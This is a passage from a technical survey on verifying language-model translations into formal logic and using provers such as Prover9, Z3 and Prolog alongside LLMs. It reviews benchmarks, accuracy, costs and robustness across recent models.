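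The third policy is often more useful, but only if the user can see which answers depend on unchecked translations. On RuleTaker, it raised the share of questions answered by 26 percentage points but led to about four wrong answers per hundred.

### Repairing a rejected formula

FOL-Proof can also help a language model correct its translation. Clark and Katz took 500 LongFaithCheck formulas with the verdict NotDerivable and gave the model three attempts to repair each:

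| Feedback to the model | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Only that the formula was rejected | 4.8% |
| A short diagnosis of the error | 22.8% |
| The diagnosis, structural differences and the closest readings as formulas | 62.6% |
| All of this, plus situations where the formulas differ | 61.6% |

Showing the model the closest readings gives away the answer, because FOL-Proof would certify any of them and the model only has to copy one. The 62.6% is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can find and correct its own mistakes. Even with these formulas available, the model failed in more than a third of cases. The 22.8% better measures how much the diagnosis helps.

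FOL-Proof measures closeness to the faulty formula, so it could steer the model towards the one-book reading when the writer meant any book. Also, a program that already has suitable formulas from the grammar could send one straight to the prover. The language model would then be needed only to choose the reading that fits the context, and FOL-Proof doesn't check that choice.

### Translating back into English

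Round-trip checks don't need a hand-built grammar. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a language model translate a rule into logic, translate the formula back into English, and translate that English into logic again. They then used Z3 to test whether the two formulas were equivalent.

This final test doesn't use the original sentence. Suppose the sentence is "everyone who ate fish and drank wine was ill", and the first formula omits the wine. The model may accurately translate that formula as "everyone who ate fish was ill", then translate this back into the same formula. The round trip succeeds because the second and third translations are good. This explains the low rejection rates in the first two columns of Clark and Katz's table. The altered formulas were wrong for the original sentence, but the model could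 still translate them into English and back.

Amrollahi and colleagues tested their method on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules. With Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first. When a rule failed, a model identified the first faulty translation and repaired it, which raised the pass rates to between 79% and 86%. GPT-5.2 almost always identified the initial translation as the faulty one. When Claude diagnosed the failures for GPT-5.2 instead, the pass rates rose to 91% and 95%.

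To check whether passing meant that a formula was faithful, one of the researchers judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed the round trip. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had minor errors. In this sample, a failed round trip was usually a false alarm. The sample is too small to establish that passing formulas are more reliable.

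Comparing the back-translation with the original sentence can reveal an omission such as the wine. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a check that looks for clauses missing from either version. Clark and Katz based the clause comparison in their test on this check. The comparison did well on ProntoQA's short sentences but poorly on LongFaithCheck, although they had adapted the method and used a small model to make the comparisons.

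### Finding a situation where two formulas disagree

CLOVER, which Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2024) present in *Divide and Translate*, uses the Z3 solver to give the language model an easier question. The model breaks a sentence into parts and builds several candidate formulas from them. Z3 groups the equivalent ones. When two formulas are not equivalent, Z3 finds a situation where one is true and the other false, and the model judges whether the original sentence is true there. CLOVER then drops the formula whose truth value doesn't match the model's judgement.

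For "Every student read a book", the situation could be the one in which Ana and Ben read different books. If the model labels the sentence true, CLOVER drops the one-book formula. CLOVER therefore keeps only one interpretation, whereas FOL-Proof accepts both. Like VERGE's comparison of translations, CLOVER misses a mistake that all the candidates share.

With GPT-4o, CLOVER scored 62.8% on AR-LSAT, a set of analytical problems from law school admission tests, compared with 42.4% for Logic-LM. Choosing a candidate at random gave 55.0% and choosing from the largest group of equivalent formulas gave 61.9%, so using situations contributed only 0.9 points of the gain. The formulas for about 40% of the problems didn't run, so CLOVER relied on chain of thought for those.

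### What a sentence-level check can't restore

FOL-Proof supports neither functions nor equality, so it can't express "Ana's mother" as mother(ana) or require that "some pets are not mammals" refer to two different pets. Its rules also exclude many relative clauses, words such as "might" and "most", and pronouns that refer to earlier sentences. These are common in ordinary prose, so FOL-Proof would probably abstain much more often on such prose than on the generated sentences in its tests.

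A translation can also lack a fact that no sentence states, and checking each sentence's translation can't restore it. In LINC's problem about Harry and *Walden*, such a check could catch the missing Book(walden), which one premise states, but not the missing Person(harry).

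## What a symbolic check adds to current models

Most of the systems described so far ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer and make fewer mistakes on the same tests. A prover or solver can still help such a model get more answers right, and it can also supply a proof that someone else can check. Accuracy figures measure only the first benefit.

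### Five recent models with and without Prover9

Canoğlu and Qara compared two of their own systems using the five models from their rerun of LINC. One system translates the whole problem for Prover9. The other, their main system, uses Prover9 to recheck answers of "Uncertain". In ProverQA, their hardest dataset, a language model wrote the English and a prover confirmed the labels. The 210 problems they used average 18 premises and need six to nine steps.

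The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ProverQA and on 225 ProofWriter problems.

| Model (reasoning setting) | ProofWriter, chain of thought | ProofWriter, whole translation | ProverQA, chain of thought | ProverQA, whole translation | ProverQA, recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (high) | 87.1 | 95.6 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano (high) | 96.0 | 99.1 | 59.0 | 69.5 | 76.2 |
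| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (default) | 72.9 | 94.7 | 59.0 | 68.1 | 78.1 |
| Grok 4.3 (low) | 85.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 74.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash (thinking on) | 93.8 | 98.2 | 71.9 | 71.4 | 78.6 |

On ProofWriter, translating the whole problem into logic beat chain of thought by 10 points on average, but by only 3 points with GPT-5 Nano. In 2023, LINC beat chain of thought by 26 points with GPT-4, though on a different sample. On 200 PrOntoQA problems, chain of thought already averaged 99.5%, which left almost no room for improvement.

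ProverQA has more room for improvement, and the recheck raised the average from 65.0% to 78.8%, because the models tended to stop reasoning too early. Before the recheck, they answered Uncertain on 47% of the problems that have a definite answer. Their unfinished arguments were mostly valid, but only about half as long as the successful ones. Giving Prover9 the original premises without the model's intermediate steps produced most of the improvement across all the datasets. Much of the benefit therefore came from a second attempt by a different method.

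These are mostly small, inexpensive models, so the results are weak evidence of how the largest ones would perform. But more reasoning doesn't always close the gap. GPT-5 Nano got only 59% on ProverQA with chain of thought, even at high reasoning effort.

The type of problem also matters, and a solver helps most when a problem requires a lot of search and little interpretation. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested the older GPT-4o on 1,000 logic puzzles about who lives in which house. On the hard ones, the model solved 9% with chain of thought and 62% when it wrote constraints for a solver. On 300 problems from EntailmentBank, whose English leaves many rules unstated, writing Prolog reduced accuracy from 82% to 27%.

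### What the answers cost

Canoğlu and Qara give no token counts or prices. Their main system needs a separate translation and prover run for each step, and the models proposed 4.4 steps per problem on average, so it is probably much more expensive than chain of thought.

McGinness and Baumgartner (2025), in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, measured computation directly. They generated 300 PrOntoQA problems of one to three steps. The problems used rules that are false in the real world and included some irrelevant statements. They tested three leading models from each of December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. Their six prompts ranged from the plain question to instructions for reasoning forwards from the facts or backwards from the query.

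With the plain question, the best score rose from 83% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 93% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. But GPT-4 had already reached 99% when told to reason backwards, so part of the later progress was that models no longer needed such instructions. Newer models also followed the instructions better. Only 46% of GPT-4's correct answers to the backward prompt contained the required steps in the requested order, compared with 97% for DeepSeek R1.

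The researchers also had three small models translate the problems into a fixed format, which a program converted for Z3. Z3 tested each query and its negation. Every PrOntoQA query is either true or false, so exactly one of the two tests should find a contradiction. If both tests gave the same result, the translation had to be wrong, and the model tried again.

The next table compares the open models, whose computation the researchers could calculate. It gives trillions of arithmetic operations per problem.

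| System | Correct | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, reasoning forwards | 98.3% | 763 |
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning forwards | 97.0% | 195 |
| DeepSeek R1, plain question | 94.3% | 148 |
| Phi-4 14B with Z3 | 100% | 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B with Z3 | 100% | 42 |
| Falcon3 10B with Z3 | 99.7% | 38 |

Gemma 3 with Z3 answered every problem correctly, using about a fifth of the computation that DeepSeek R1 used to reason forwards. Z3's share was negligible, since both tests together took 300 to 400 milliseconds of processor time, nearly all of it for starting up and reading the problem. These savings depend on easy translation, though. PrOntoQA's sentences follow a few patterns, and the prompt showed the models three translated examples.

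*Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* compares translating a problem for a solver with asking a model several times. On 120 generated ordering problems, Qwen3-4B got 98.3% right with one translation and a solver, but 70.0% with a majority vote over five answers. The study also found groups of problems where a single direct answer was the better choice, because the model was already reliable and translation only added work.

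### Long chains of simple rules

Translation errors make it hard to tell how well a model reasons. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) avoided this issue by giving models problems already written in Prolog.

The ProLong benchmark has 2,400 questions with proofs up to 22 rules deep. Each program comes with one query that the facts and rules prove and another whose proof fails because a fact has changed. No rule refers back to itself, and every predicate has only one rule, so a solver never has to choose between rules. SWI-Prolog, which searches by SLD resolution, answers even the largest problems in half a second.

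All eight language models did well on short proofs, but most performed close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well up to depth 12, but its accuracy then fell sharply and was near chance at depth 22. The researchers capped most models' output at 64,000 tokens, so a higher limit might have helped.

Deeper problems are also longer, reaching about 62,000 tokens at depth 22. To separate the two effects, the researchers asked four open models questions of different depths about programs of similar length, around 2,600 tokens. Average accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10, so depth reduces accuracy even when length is similar. Length reduces it too, since average accuracy at depth 0 was 99% in the original test, where the programs had only about 130 tokens.

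As on ProverQA, the models usually failed by giving up. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries for lack of support. Even correct rejections often had the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries at that depth, but its summaries named the fact that was actually missing in only 34 cases. (GPT-5.5 also did the first analysis of these summaries, and the researchers checked a tenth of the results by hand.)

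### Changed wording and irrelevant sentences

A method can score well on a benchmark because the problems resemble text the model has seen. Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, tested this with 81 FOLIO problems and a second version of each, in which earlier researchers had swapped key nouns for implausible ones without changing the logic. The table gives the percentage correct on the original and then on the changed version.

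| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85.2 / 44.4 | 87.7 / 61.7 | 60.5 / 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 / 48.1 | 92.6 / 72.8 | 60.5 / 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.0 / 65.4 | 87.7 / 86.4 | 66.7 / 66.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90.1 / 72.8 | 92.6 / 90.1 | 69.1 / 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.6 / 81.5 | 88.9 / 90.1 | 70.4 / 74.1 |

New nouns never changed LINC's accuracy by more than five points. They can affect Prover9's verdict only through the translation into logic. But chain of thought was more accurate than LINC on the changed problems with all five models, and with three of them its accuracy was about as steady as LINC's.

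Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, added irrelevant sentences to 520 problems from the LogicBench dataset and tested seven models. Average accuracy stayed at 73% to 74% without a prover, but fell by 4 to 11 points with translation and a prover. The model has to translate the added sentences too, and one syntax error can stop the prover. Sentences that looked like logic problems did more harm than facts from Wikipedia, which the models mostly left out of their translations.

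The researchers also inserted a negation into a premise of 160 problems, which reversed the correct answer and often made the premise contradict common sense. Average accuracy fell by 12 to 13 points with or without a prover. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 80% to 68% with chain of thought, and from 84% to 64% with a prover. A prover can't correct the error when a model leaves "not" out of the formula. Neither study included the larger reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, which may do better.

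### Contradictory premises

In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) tested what models do when the premises contradict each other. They generated small sets of facts and rules from one template, with several questions about each set, and then added a contradictory fact. They labelled every question about a contradictory set False because they held that reasoning should stop at a contradiction.

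BERT, Qwen2 and TinyLlama got every original set right but none of the contradictory ones. The fall from 100% to 0% is less dramatic than it looks, because a model that kept its earlier answers would score zero. A set counts as right only if all its answers match the labels, and at least one answer in each set had been True before the researchers added the contradiction.

Among the larger models, which were scored question by question, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 56.0% of 800 questions and Gemma 3 4B to 43.9%. GPT-4o often pointed out a contradiction in the premises and then ignored it. For example, given "A", "if A then B" and "not B", it would still conclude B.

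Contradictory premises entail everything, so that conclusion is valid in classical logic. The label False is a convention, and the scores partly measure whether a model follows it. An answer such as Aristotle's "Self-Contradictory" would make a clearer test. Still, a user would want to know that the premises conflict. After additional training to check the premises first, models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters got all the held-out contradictory sets right, so small models can learn to do this, at least for one template.

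### Can models write and check proofs themselves?

A strong model might make a separate prover unnecessary by writing formal proofs itself. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on this with a benchmark called ProofGrid. Most of its 15 tasks use NDL, a proof language small enough to explain in a short prompt. In one form of NDL, each line states a formula and the earlier lines it follows from:

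lemma_35 := (A2 & ~B5 ==> C8) from lemma_5, lemma_2, premise_12

The tasks include writing proofs, finding errors in them and filling in missing parts. A program checks the written proofs, repairs small slips, such as a missing bracket or the two halves of an "and" in the wrong order, and reports the first serious error. This matters because a model can have the right idea and still write it down badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, explained one proof correctly in English, but its formal version failed because it wrongly grouped three statements joined by "and".

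On 400 fairly easy proof-writing problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. On a harder set, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. Newer models make fewer mistakes per line, with conservative estimates of the error rate per line at 4.0% for GPT-5 and 0.9% for GPT-5.2. If errors were independent, a 100-line proof would still have only about a 40% chance of being error-free at the 0.9% rate.

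One proof-checking task used 300 proofs, mostly from resolution provers. The researchers introduced errors into 53 of them, and a model had to accept the valid proofs and locate the error in each of the others.

| Model | All 300 proofs | The 53 with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 64% |
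| GPT-4o | 2% | 2% |

A model that accepted every proof would have scored 82%, so the second column is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro never accepted a faulty proof, although it sometimes misidentified where the error was. Across all the models, the most common mistake was rejecting a valid proof.

Models also contradict themselves. They often write a step in a proof that they reject when they see it on its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou measure this with an index. If r is the share of a model's judgements that conflict with its other judgements, the index is

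1 − log(1 + 5r) / log 6

The score is 1 for a model with no conflicts and 0 if every judgement conflicts with another. A conflict rate of 10% lowers it to about 0.77. Even the best models had many such conflicts.

The strongest models had the most trouble checking proofs of De Bruijn formulas. In their usual form, these formulas express a fact about odd and even numbers. For example, if an odd number of guests sit around a table and each orders either fish or soup, two neighbours must order the same dish, because the dishes can't alternate all the way around. The test used the 15 odd sizes from 11 to 39. Some of the proofs have hundreds of steps and contain very large formulas written out in full.

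Other parity problems are hard for resolution itself. For example, eleven guests cannot each have shaken hands with an odd number of the others, because eleven odd numbers have an odd sum and every handshake adds two to the total. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that, for some patterns of which guests could have met, the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with the number of guests. The extension of resolution that Braun studied can add up the constraints and refute them quickly, but a prover limited to ordinary resolution would run out of time on large cases.

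### A proof that someone else can check

A prover may well add less and less accuracy as models improve. The best models of 2025 solved almost all of the PrOntoQA problems without one, and by early 2026 some could check long proofs with few mistakes. Later models will probably solve deeper problems than those GPT-5.5 failed to solve. A model that can run programs could also use SWI-Prolog or Z3 without a special system built around it.

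Users can't tell from a model's high accuracy rate whether a particular answer is right. If a model is correct 99% of the time, its wrong answers may look as convincing as its right ones. A formal proof supports a particular answer, and a small program can check the proof regardless of who or what wrote it. This benefit doesn't shrink as models improve, and it may become easier to obtain because better models can write more of the proofs.

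*FormalProofBench* (2026) tested 13 models on graduate-level mathematics, counted only formally verified proofs, and gives an idea of what such proofs cost. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, proving 33.5% of the problems. Its attempts took 67 minutes and cost $1.34 on average, or about $4 per successful proof. GPT-5 Nano proved 12.5% at five cents per attempt, or about 40 cents per success, though presumably on easier problems. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

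A valid proof can still give the wrong answer if the formulas it starts from mistranslate the problem. When Canoğlu and Qara's models translated whole problems for Prover9, answers of True were always correct on ProofWriter, but only 91% were correct on FOLIO and 82% on ProverQA. Answers of False were correct at least 98% of the time on all three datasets. One likely reason for the difference is that some translations were contradictory. A prover can prove both a statement and its negation from contradictory formulas, so it confirms whichever it tests first.

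The main system in that study is the most accurate, but it doesn't give the most proofs. It keeps the model's True or False answer even when Prover9 has confirmed only some of the steps. Canoğlu and Qara therefore recommend whole-problem translation for users who need a proof and their main system for users who need accuracy. Partial checks are still informative. On FOLIO, the model's own answer was right 87% of the time when Prover9 confirmed every step, and 79% when it confirmed only some of them.
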